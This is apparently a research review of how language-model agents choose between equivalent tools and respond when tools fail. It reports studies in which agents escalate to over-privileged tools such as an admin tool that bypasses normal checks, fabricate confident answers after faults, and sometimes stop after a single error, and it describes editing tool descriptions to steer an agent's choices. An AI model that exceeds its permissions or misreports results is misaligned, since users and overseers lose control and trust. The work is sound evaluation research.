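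The programmer Armin Ronacher reported errors that are harder to explain by a general lack of ability. Newer Claude models made mistakes when calling the editing tool in Pi, another coding harness. In a July summary of the report, Willison (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had the problem but older Claude models did not. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code, whose editing tool takes a simpler set of arguments, or with something very similar. The errors disappeared in his tests when he turned on strict tool invocation, which forces each call to fit the schema. This shows that a model can get worse at using an unfamiliar interface as it improves overall, but Ronacher had no access to the training data and could not test the cause he proposed.

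### Whether popularity explains the choices

Most model developers do not disclose their training data, so researchers usually estimate training frequency from public code, market shares or GitHub stars. Twist and colleagues point out a problem with this for Python, which was not historically the most used language and first had the most contributors on GitHub in 2024. If the models had been trained on an even sample of GitHub, their answers should have used a more balanced mix of languages. Twist and colleagues infer that developers probably favour Python when they select training data or during later training.

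If so, training frequency could still explain the preference, but popularity in the world would be a poor measure of that frequency. The explanation would also be hard to test, because a researcher could attribute any mismatch, such as the near absence of Azure, to an undisclosed mix of data. The CloudAPIBench result for StarCoder2 largely avoids this objection because the code it was trained on is public, but it concerns whether models can call an API correctly, not which API they prefer.

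Models may also favor popular tools because those tools are better or because users often want them. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data. One experiment by Twist and colleagues makes quality a less convincing explanation for the choice of language. They asked the models to list the best languages for the same five projects, and a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini ranked Go and Rust highest, but used JavaScript in 73 percent of its answers, Python in 28 percent and Go in 2 percent.

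A model could still be justified in departing from the recommendation if it makes fewer mistakes in a familiar language. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma (2026) gave six agents tasks in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which is deliberately awkward to write. Preferring a familiar language was a sign of skill in these tasks. The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then tested and corrected those programs.

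These objections do not undermine the evidence that models' choices are highly concentrated, which holds whatever the cause, or the evidence that the surrounding code or a direct instruction can change a choice. The claim that training frequency produces the preference is much less certain without experiments that change only a tool's name or a model's exposure to it. Experimental work on coding agents has barely begun. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) reports finding no controlled study of what makes an agent import a library instead of writing its own code, and presents a plan for one that varies the agent's instructions.

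There is even less evidence from deployed agents about what happens after a tool fails. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* reports that errors stay in the context and can worsen the model's later decisions, and that an agent sometimes goes "off the rails completely after a failed tool call". It does not report how often this happens or whether it is more common with familiar tools.

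## Controlled experiments on choosing between tools that work

To separate a tool's familiarity from its quality, experimenters give models several tools that do the same job. They can then change one thing at a time, such as a tool's name, its description, or how much text about it the model was trained on.

### Measuring a preference among equals

Blankenstein and colleagues sorted real services from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers sell access to online software, into ten clusters of five interchangeable services. Each cluster covered one task, such as weather forecasting or language identification. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per cluster that all five services could answer, and the team removed by hand any that favoured one provider. Models often prefer whatever comes first in a list, so the team ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

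An unbiased model would send 20 percent of its calls to each service. The team measured the departure from equal shares as a total variation distance:

bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |Pₖ − 1/K|)

Here K is the number of services and each P is the share of calls that one service receives. Suppose a model divides its calls among five weather services in shares of 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0 percent. Equal shares would be 20 percent each, so the differences are 40, 0, 10, 10 and 20 points. These add up to 80 points, and half of that gives a bias of 0.40. This means 40 percent of the calls would have to move to other services to make the shares equal. With five services, the highest possible bias is 0.80, when one service gets every call.

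The team applied the same formula to positions in the list. A model that always called the first service listed would have a positional bias of 0.80 but no bias towards any service, because the rotation puts each one first equally often. The averages over all ten clusters were:

| Model | Bias towards services | Bias towards positions | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
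| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

All seven models were clearly biased, and for four of them the order of the list mattered more than which services were on it. Order tended to matter less in clusters where a model had a strong favourite, because the model chose that service wherever it was listed.

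Making the models' output more random helped only a little. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 2 lowered GPT-3.5's mean bias from 0.350 to 0.285. The preference is therefore already present in the model's probabilities and doesn't arise only because software picks the most probable option.

Five of the models, each from a different company, tended to favour the same services. Their training data probably overlap, so they may have seen the same services often. But they may also respond in the same way to a well-written description, and the shares alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

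### How much the wording of a schema matters

To look for causes, Blankenstein and colleagues first compared each service's share with seven of its features. The best predictor was how closely the service's description resembled the users' requests. But the seven features together explained only 14 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39 percent in ToolLLaMA's.

One of the features, the service's age, is a rough proxy for training frequency, since older services have had longer to appear in public code. The three models for which the team reports correlations chose older services slightly less often, but the correlations (−0.14 to −0.20) could easily be due to chance in a sample of 50 services.

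The team then garbled parts of the schemas and measured how much the choices changed, again as a total variation distance. For Gemini, garbling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters shifted 45 percent of the choices. Garbling only the favourite's description shifted 42 percent, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted 34 percent. Replacing the names with random 20-character strings had a smaller and less predictable effect. GPT-3.5 also responded more to changed descriptions than to changed names.

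The result for names fits poorly with the frequency explanation. If a model called a service because it recognised the name, replacing the name with a random string should have removed most of the preference. A model might still recognise a service from its description, but not once the description is garbled too. Yet garbling the descriptions and parameter texts made the choices less even. Gemini's distance from equal shares rose to more than 0.4, and it stayed there when the names were random as well. Some of the bias therefore doesn't depend on recognising the services.

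Wording can also create a preference between identical tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool, with names that differed only by an added digit. They measured how often a model called each copy with correct arguments, and a model could call both. When the descriptions also matched, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2 percent of tests and the second in 13.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second.

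They then edited one description and tested both orders. The single edit with the largest effect added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective one for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3 percent of tests and the original in 10.5 percent, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was nearly eight to one. Combining this sentence with a longer description, a usage example, and claims about popularity and maintenance raised the ratios to 12 to one for GPT-4.1 and 11 to one for Qwen2.5-7B.

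Another edit added that Google had developed the tool. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy in 66.7 percent of tests and the original in 46.5 percent, while the edit hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's choices. A famous name increased use much less than a direct instruction to call the tool did.

Both copies were equally familiar, so training frequency cannot explain these differences. The results show that a tool's description, which a developer can easily edit, also influences which tool a model chooses. Faghih and colleagues did not test a well-described unknown tool against a badly described famous one, so their results don't show which of those a model would choose.

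### Common and uncommon forms

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their design is also more directly relevant to frequency. They used the schemas of 367,174 published tools to identify common names and parameters for five tasks, such as sending an email or reporting a software problem. They then offered the models tools that differed in a single field, which had a common form in some tools and a rarer form in others.

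Common tool names made little difference to which tool the models chose. After adjusting for list position, the team found a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 combinations of model and task. When tools for reporting a software problem differed only in name, four of the five models chose the first one listed in 79 to 96 percent of trials. Parameters mattered much more, with models clearly favouring the common form in 22 of 28 combinations.

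A follow-up suggests that the preference for common parameters comes from their meaning, though it looks like an effect of frequency. In an email tool, the field for the recipient is usually called `to`. When the team renamed it `recipient_id` in one of two tools, that tool's share of the calls fell to between 1 and 10 percent. When they renamed it `receiver`, the share was 35 to 51 percent. The share probably fell further with `recipient_id` because that name suggests an identification number, while the users' requests gave an email address. The drop disappeared when the team added the same explanation of the field to both tools.

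The models' choices also depended on the request, so they were not simply calling the tool they had seen most often. When users named a code repository and its owner separately, all five models favoured tools with a separate field for each. When users gave the same information as a single path, this preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. When a request asked for an email to be copied to a second person, all five models chose the only tool that could do this, even when it came second in the list.

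Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters mattered least. This doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' result, because Blankenstein's team garbled the explanations of the parameters but left the field names readable, while Li's team changed the field names and their structure. A form's frequency among published tools also indicates only roughly how often it appeared in a model's training data.

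### What extra exposure does

The most direct way to test the effect of training frequency is to change a model's training data and keep the tools the same. Blankenstein and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Text Language by API-Ninjas, a service that identifies the language of a text. Before the extra training, the model almost never chose this service over the four alternatives.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write documents of about 1,200 words in many styles, such as blog posts, release notes and troubleshooting guides. All of them mentioned the service by name and described what it does, and about half also covered its parameters. The full set came to about 3.5 million tokens. Qwen3-8B learned to predict this text as it would in ordinary pre-training, although the team trained added components called adapters instead of updating all its weights. They then repeated the selection test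 at several points, with 500 runs each time:

| Training completed | Share of calls to the service | Calls in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 3 |
| One third | 12.2% | 61 |
| Two thirds | 12.2% | 61 |
| All | 12.8% | 64 |

The requests, schemas and settings were the same throughout, and a rise from 3 calls to 61 is far too large to be chance. Something in the training caused it, most likely the exposure to the service. This is stronger evidence than any correlation between popularity and choice, because the service didn't become better or easier to find in the meantime.

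Even after training on millions of tokens about the service, however, the model called it less often than the 20 percent an even split would give, and the other four services received 87 percent of the calls. The last two thirds of the text added only 0.6 percentage points, so the preference did not grow in proportion to exposure. This may be partly because the training schedule shrank the weight updates as the run went on. By comparison, adding a single sentence to a tool led to more than seven times as much use as its unedited copy received, although the two experiments used different models and tests.

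The rise may also have had causes other than repetition. The documents described what the service does as well as repeating its name, so they may have helped the model match the service to the request. The service's share also started near zero, so any disturbance that made the model's choices more even would have raised it. The team compared the trained model only with the untrained one. A better control would be a second copy trained on just as much text about a rival service. If each copy moved towards the service it was trained on, general disturbance could not be the reason. The experiment covered only one service and one fairly small model.

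Comparisons between finished models also suggest that tool preferences come from training, though they don't isolate the effect of frequency. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used tool choices to check whether a company selling access to a model runs the model it advertises. The study gave 36 open models 20 tasks, each with several equivalent tools in random order, and repeated each task 50 times. The choices distinguished every pair of models.

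Models from the same family made more similar choices. In seven of the eight families with more than one member, the average distance to models outside the family was 1.8 to 3 times the average distance within it. The exception was Hermes, a set of models made by applying one fine-tuning recipe to three base models. Each Hermes model stayed closer to its own base than to the other two, so the recipe left most of the earlier preferences in place. But later training can change preferences a great deal. A version of Qwen3 trained for extended reasoning was about 14 times farther from the other Qwen3 models than they were from one another.

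In a test of 12 models, the fingerprints still worked when the team replaced every tool name with a random string. As in the experiment with garbled schemas, much of the difference between models' choices does not depend on recognising names.

### Filtering, then choosing at random

Developers can reduce the bias without knowing its cause. Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model, Qwen3-14B, read the request and list the tools that could handle it. The software then picks one of these at random and offers only that tool to the main model.

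The team tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of which were suitable. Its precision was 99.6 percent, meaning almost every tool it kept could do the job. Its recall was 88.6 percent, so it wrongly dropped about one suitable tool in nine. It returned exactly the right set for 69 percent of requests. These errors affect fairness more than accuracy, because the provider of a dropped tool loses business but the user still gets a tool that works.

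With the filter in place, the average bias towards services fell from 0.338 to 0.108, and the bias towards positions fell from 0.422 to 0.079. In the weather cluster, however, GPT-4.1 mini still used one service less often than the others. The team suggests that the model may have difficulty calling this service correctly even when it is the only one available.

Random choice only makes sense if the suitable tools really are equally good. If one service answers 95 percent of requests and another 60 percent, an even split lowers the success rate. The filter also reads only descriptions, so it would keep a service that had just gone down. If the agent drew again from the same five tools after an error, it would have a one-in-five chance of getting the broken one. The method removes unjustified preferences, but also any that the agent had good reason to learn. (Tool dropout, a training method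 covered later, also uses chance, by hiding tools while the model learns.)

### Names that a model expects

Familiarity can also affect how a model writes a call. Models tend to produce particular tool names and argument names even before they read a schema. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measured this tool prior by giving six open models requests without any list of tools and asking each model for a tool ten times per request. On average, a model's most common answer to a request made up between 61 and 78 percent of its answers. When the models received a tool's name but not its schema, they were also fairly consistent in the argument names they invented.

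This causes trouble when the actual tool has a different name. Small models sometimes call a plausible tool that doesn't exist, even with the correct list in front of them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, treat this as a mismatch between the schema and the naming habits that the model learned in pre-training. Their method, PA-Tool, changes the names and leaves the model as it is:

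1. The model reads a tool's description and proposes a name for it, 32 times, with some randomness.
2. PA-Tool scores each proposal by counting how many of the others are nearly identical to it. The team calls this score peakedness.
3. The proposal with the highest score becomes the tool's new name. If there is a tie, PA-Tool takes the one closest to the name the model gives when the randomness is turned off.

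The method does the same for parameters. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. Two names count as nearly identical if this distance is at most a fifth of the length of the longest proposal.

Suppose a model makes five proposals for a currency tool. The longest, `currency_rates`, has 14 characters, so the limit is 2.8, which allows two edits:

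| Proposal | Other proposals within two edits | Peakedness |
|---|---|---|
| `fx_lookup` | the second `fx_lookup` | 1 |
| `fx_lookup` | the first `fx_lookup` | 1 |
| `currency_rate` | `currency_rates` (one edit), `currency_data` (two edits) | 2 |
| `currency_rates` | `currency_rate` | 1 |
| `currency_data` | `currency_rate` | 1 |

PA-Tool would choose `currency_rate`, although the model generated `fx_lookup` more often. The method is based on the idea that a model's outputs cluster around patterns that appeared often in its training data. Researchers had already used this clustering to detect whether a model's training data included a test's questions.

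Lee and colleagues checked this by training four small models on a set of tool schemas for up to 100 passes. Peakedness rose with exposure in all four, by as much as 25.8 percent. This supports the claim that repeated exposure makes a model's proposals more alike. It doesn't show that every high-scoring name was frequent in pre-training, because an obvious name such as `currency_converter` might score highly just because the description suggests it.

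The new names usually helped. In MetaTool, a test of tool selection, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks that need several tools rose from 78.7 to 88.3 percent. Llama3.2-3B's score for recognising when no tool was suitable rose from 43.6 to 60.6 percent. Exceptions included Qwen2.5-3B, which got slightly worse at the tasks that need several tools. Large models gained less on average, and Llama3.3-70B barely changed.

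For Llama3.1-8B, calls to non-existent tools fell by 80 percent on MetaTool. They fell by only about 15 percent, from 115 to 98, when the same model acted as a shop's customer-service agent in τ-Bench, a test with simulated customers. The share of τ-Bench tasks it completed rose from 9.7 to 11.1 percent.

The new names are also clearer, so familiarity may not be the only reason for these gains. PA-Tool renamed Figlet, which turns text into large letters made of characters, as `ascii_converter`. Three people with software experience compared the old and new names without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in just over half of their answers and the old one in about 10 percent. When two experts renamed the tools by hand, Llama3.1-8B did almost as well as with PA-Tool's names. At telling similar tools apart, for instance, it scored 69.3 percent with the experts' names and 70.4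 percent with PA-Tool's. Llama3.2-3B showed a larger gap on the same task, scoring 58.6 percent with the experts' names and 65.7 percent with PA-Tool's. Clear naming may therefore account for most of the benefit in some models but not in others.

### Why names matter in one experiment and not in another

Tool names strongly affected which tools these small models chose. In RoTBench, another test of tool use, slight misspellings of the tool names lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right tool from 58.1 to 37.1 percent, although the descriptions were unchanged. Accuracy fell to 31.9 percent with reversed or meaningless names, but only to 48.6 percent when ordinary names were attached to the wrong tools. Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found only modest effects when they replaced names with random strings.

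Model size is probably part of the reason. The RoTBench results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, while the experiments on garbled names used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. The tasks also differed. With five interchangeable services, no choice is wrong, and if all five names are meaningless, no name gives a service an advantage. In RoTBench only one tool is right, and the model must write its name exactly, so a model that understands the request but corrects a misspelled name gets no credit.

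Another experiment by Lee and colleagues helps to separate choosing a tool from writing its name. They used software that prevents a model from writing any tool name that isn't on the list. The table gives the percentage of RoTBench requests for which each model selected the right tool:

| Model | Original names | New names | Original names, only valid ones allowed | New names, only valid ones allowed |
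|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 18.1 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 63.8 |

Renaming helped all four models when they could write anything. Once the software blocked invalid names, renaming helped only Llama3.2-3B and slightly hurt the other three. The software also forces replies into the right format, which explains part of the large gains for the Qwen models. But the pattern suggests that, on this test, familiar names mostly helped the models write a valid call and had less effect on which tool they chose.

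Renaming still added between 0.2 and 4.1 percentage points on the part of MetaTool that requires telling similar tools apart, even when invalid names were blocked. So a familiar name can make a small model somewhat more likely to select the right tool, while most larger models seem to rely more on the descriptions and parameters.

### A familiar tool and a file left unopened

A familiar tool may also influence what else an agent does. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call environmental curiosity, an agent's tendency to notice and investigate unexpected information that could help it. In SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they put a complete solution in the agent's working folder in a file named `solution.sh`. They recorded whether the agent saw the file in its results and whether it then opened or ran the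 file.

Agents running on three different models came across the file in 53 to 98 percent of runs but used it in only 6 to 17 percent. Distrust does not seem to be the reason. The team had one of the three models, GLM-4.7, review its own reasoning and that of gpt-oss-120b in runs where they had ignored a solution. It found no case where the agent suspected a trap.

The team then varied the tools. One version of the agent had only a terminal, in which it could type any command. The other also had `str_replace_editor`, a file-editing tool Anthropic introduced in 2024 that has since become standard in coding agents. The team tried both versions with two models in two harnesses. In all four comparisons, agents with the editor were less likely to use the solution after seeing it.

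One of the models was a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the team had fine-tuned only on runs with a terminal. Adding the editor lowered its chance of using a discovered solution by 13.7 percent in one harness and 48.3 percent in the other, in relative terms. For example, if it used 20 of every 100 solutions it saw when it had only a terminal, it would use about 17 in the first harness and 10 in the second when it also had the editor.

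Engländer and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from pre-training, since the editor was absent from their fine-tuning. They conjecture that an agent with a dedicated editing tool starts editing straight away instead of exploring first. But Command A Reasoning was already a finished model when they began, so its earlier fine-tuning may have included the editor. They also didn't test an equivalent editor with an invented name, so the effect could come from having any dedicated editor rather than from familiarity with this one.

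The agents also solved more problems with the editor, both with the planted solution and on the original benchmark, so using the specialised tool was a good decision overall, even though it made them less likely to examine something useful. The same habit could hurt their performance if the tool stopped working and they had to notice an alternative.

None of these experiments tests whether models keep calling a familiar tool after it fails. Blankenstein and colleagues, Faghih and colleagues, and Li and colleagues recorded which tool a model called first, but did not study what it did after an error. The coding agents did run their tools, but nobody made the preferred one fail. RoTBench comes closest, because some of its tasks begin with a conversation that already contains a failed call, such as one with the wrong parameters. However, it scores whether the next call is correct and doesn't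 compare how long a model stays with a familiar tool and an unfamiliar one after the same error.

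## Tests in which tools fail

Researchers test how an agent responds to a failing tool by breaking one on purpose, a method known as fault injection. The harness runs most calls normally but intercepts a chosen one and returns a prepared error or a false result. In an early example, *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator to see whether they would notice wrong answers that came without an error message.

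### How to break a tool

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used four faults. Applied to the weather example, they would look like this:

| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout error instead of a forecast |
| Missing tool | A notice that the service is no longer available |
| Changed schema | An unknown-argument error for `location`, as if the provider had renamed that parameter |
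| Silently wrong result | A normal-looking forecast with a false temperature |

Faults also differ in how long they last. In Kraishan's test, each fault occurs only once. In ToolMaze, the test by Zhu and colleagues, a fault affects either the first call to a tool or every call to it. When any of several tools can do a task, ToolMaze breaks whichever one the agent calls first and keeps the others working, so every agent that reaches this step encounters the fault and has a working alternative.

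The researcher then records whether the agent repeats the call exactly, tries the same tool with other arguments, switches to another tool or stops. Some agents instead call a tool that doesn't exist or make up an answer.

Studies count these actions differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. One study may count a repetition when the same call appears twice anywhere in a task, while another may count one only when the same call appears three times in a row.

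### Agents that keep calling

Kraishan's study, from October 2026, ran six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 tasks such as managing files and booking travel. The table shows how often they made at least three consecutive calls to one tool after a fault:

| Fault | Same tool, any arguments | Same tool, same arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% |
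| Changed schema | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Silently wrong result | 22.2% | 0.8% |

The agents often stayed with a tool but almost never sent the same request three times. Their first action after the fault differed from the failed call in 66 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the model. An immediate identical retry is the right response to a timeout, but at most about a third of the trials contained one.

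Even the 22.2 percent probably overstates how often agents got stuck. Each fault occurred only once, so a second call after a timeout would normally work, and a third might serve another part of the task, such as moving another file. The rate was highest when tools returned wrong results without reporting an error, so the agents had no error to ignore. Kraishan gives no rate for trials without a fault, so some of these repeated calls may have had nothing to do with failure.

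Exact repetition was much more common for some models in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, published in May 2026. Its agents answered questions by querying databases of facts (GrailQA and GraphQ) or by searching Wikipedia (HotpotQA). When they planned one call at a time, the share of tasks with at least one repeated identical call was:

| Model | GrailQA | GraphQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
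| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.3% | 35.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0% | 3.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Gemini-3-Flash's rate on HotpotQA rose to 66.9 percent when the search tool used only the top document instead of the top ten, which made failed searches more likely. In one such run, the model searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent exactly the same search again. In its written reasoning before each search, it described the work as if it had just begun.

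The count includes repeated calls that did not follow a failure. Still, repetition is harder to justify here than after a timeout, because a database query that finds nothing will usually find nothing a moment later. The models also differed widely, although all four had the same tools and tasks. If familiarity with the tools caused the repetition, that familiarity would have to be far stronger in Gemini-3-Flash than in GPT-4.1-mini.

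An agent may also continue a pattern already in its context. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with logs from web and programming tasks in which an agent had already repeated itself. They gave a model each log up to that point and asked for the next action. Another model judged whether the action was unfaithful to the information in the log. In July 2025, the failure rate was 23 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

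These rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human ratings only about 76 percent of the time. A test would also need matching logs without the repetition to show that the repetition caused the failures. But the method has an advantage for studying context frequency, because every model receives the same repeated actions, whether or not it would have produced them.

ToolMaze, from June 2026, tests newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents get stuck in futile loops of trial and error on complex tasks, but they don't report how often agents repeated a call. Their measure of wasted effort gives every failed run the worst possible score, whether the agent made 20 useless calls or gave up after one.

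With a prompt that warned them about possible failures, the models recovered from 81 percent of temporary failures with an explicit error, but from only 38 percent of permanent ones. Retrying solves only temporary failures, so the gap could mean that agents retry too much. It could equally mean that they struggle to plan another route or to recognise that none exists.

A flaw in ToolMaze's harness may also have affected the results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reused the test, found that models sometimes wrote several calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first but kept all of them in the context, so a model could later proceed as if the others had run.

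### Agents that switch or stop

Agents can also abandon a tool too soon after it fails. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with more power than the task needs, such as administrator access. Any of the six can do the task. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error and the second succeeds, while the more powerful tools always work.

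In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard enrolment tool returns HTTP 503 with a request to try again. Qwen3-4B instead called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrolled the student without the normal checks.

Six of the 11 models in the main comparison used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones in more than 30 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in only 9.7 percent, but more often as errors accumulated. It chose a powerful tool at the outset in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

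A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026), confirmed that failures cause most of this switching, at least in two Qwen models. When every tool worked on the first call, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8 percent of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6 percent. When the standard tools failed on their first call, Qwen3-8B turned to a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones in 57 percent of scenarios, and Qwen3-30B did so in 63 percent.

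The follow-up tested eight models, and its results show how differently they handle the same errors. A standard tool works only on its second call, so an agent that finishes without a powerful tool must have gone back to a tool that had failed. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with each outcome under the default prompt:

| Model | Powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Powerful tool after trying all standard ones | Finished by returning to a standard tool | Not finished |
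|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 14 | 6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38 | 39 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 19 | 44 | 4 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18 | 69 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 10 | 51 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 0 | 69 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This was safe, but a single retry would have completed the task.

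Llama-3.1-8B never moved to a powerful tool after a failure. It went back to a standard tool and finished in 69 percent of scenarios, more than any other model. In another 18 percent, it called a tool that did not exist, which ended the run. When Parkinson and colleagues added a note about each tool's power to its description, that share rose to 54 percent. Longer tool descriptions seem to have been a bigger problem for this small model than repeatedly calling a tool that fails.

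DeepSeek-v3.2 left runs unfinished for a different reason, as it called no tool at all in 33 percent of scenarios. The rates also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools too early in 56 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent in the follow-up. The teams may have run the model differently.

ToolPrivBench is unusual because a sensible strategy, trying another standard tool after an error, always produces a new error. After three errors in a row, an agent might reasonably suspect a wider outage, so Claude's decision to stop is more defensible than its low completion rate suggests. Even so, the results contradict any general claim that agents keep calling failing tools. Five of the eight models ended fewer than one in five scenarios by returning to a standard tool, and they used a powerful tool in most scenarios.

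To stop, an agent must also recognise that it cannot finish. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (March 2025), Treviño, Contant and colleagues removed a necessary tool from the list and asked models whether they had the right tools for the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the problem in 70 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 6 percent. Yet GPT-4o solved slightly more of the tasks, 28 percent compared with 25, because models could do some of them, such as telling a joke, without a tool. No call fails in this test, so it does not measure how models respond to errors.

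An agent that stops calling tools may not report the failure honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026) found that 6 to 26 percent of runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer. This happened when agents accepted faulty data as soon as they saw it, before any retry.

### What decides the next action

Agents rarely overlook an explicit error. In Kraishan's trials, they treated the result as a problem 91 percent of the time when it contained an error message, compared with 59 percent when it was silently wrong and 27 percent when nothing was wrong. An agent that continues to use a failing tool has thus usually registered the failure, and the question is why it chooses that response. (How the wording and placement of the error affect the choice is a separate subject, covered later.)

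Parkinson's team told the models to use the tool with the fewest permissions and, after a failure, to retry it or try others at the same level first. With these instructions, the share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B finished with only standard tools rose from 19 to 40 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 12 to 30 percent. When the tool descriptions also showed each tool's power, Qwen3.5-397B reached 51 percent.

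In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With the default prompt, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels showing how powerful each tool was, it tried all three standard tools before switching. With the labels and the instruction, it called the first standard tool again, and the call worked. The labels alone mostly delayed the switch, probably because they contained no advice to retry.

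Training can also change how a model responds to tool failures. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of good behaviour and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for finishing with standard tools and lowest for using a powerful one too early. The rate of premature switching to powerful tools fell from 65 to 27 percent, so the training in effect made the model more persistent. But standard tools always recovered on the second call in both the reinforcement learning and the test, so the model may have learned to expect recovery, and its behaviour after permanent failures would need a separate test.

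The harness also affects how often an agent repeats itself. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, some agents wrote a complete plan at the start and revised it only when a call failed. Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 5.9 percent of HotpotQA tasks with this method, compared with 45.5 percent when it planned step by step. In the harder setting, the rates were 13.9 percent and 66.9 percent. The team suggests that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan encourages a model to reconsider its strategy. The model also makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to repeat a call. Its weights were the same in both cases, so training alone cannot account for the repetition.

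Some repeated calls are caused by the software running the model. According to Woo and colleagues, Google's software for building agents has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model. A researcher who has only the log of calls could wrongly attribute these retries to the model.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests varies how often the failing tool appeared in the model's training data. Yang's team invented the tools in ToolPrivBench, partly to reduce the chance that models had already seen them. ToolMaze's tools imitate real services, but it does not compare well-known services with obscure ones. The claim that models keep calling a failing tool for longer because they saw it often in training therefore remains untested.

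A direct test could combine methods that already exist:

1. Invent two weather services with equivalent schemas and train two copies of an open model. One copy learns from several million tokens of text about the first service. The other learns from the same text with the second service's name in its place. Each service is then familiar to one copy and new to the other, so a more appealing name cannot explain the result.
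2. Offer both services while they work, and record which one each copy chooses. If the training has not changed the choices, the exposure was too weak to test anything further.
3. Start new tasks from a log in which one service, picked at random, has already failed one, two or three times. Keep the other service working. The familiar and unfamiliar services then have the same number of failed calls in the context, which keeps context frequency equal.
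4. Use a temporary error in half the tasks and a permanent one in the other half. Record whether the model repeats the call, changes its arguments, switches or stops.

Comparing how often the models return to each failed service would not be enough to show overconfidence, because a model that prefers the familiar service will return to it more often even if it takes the error fully into account.

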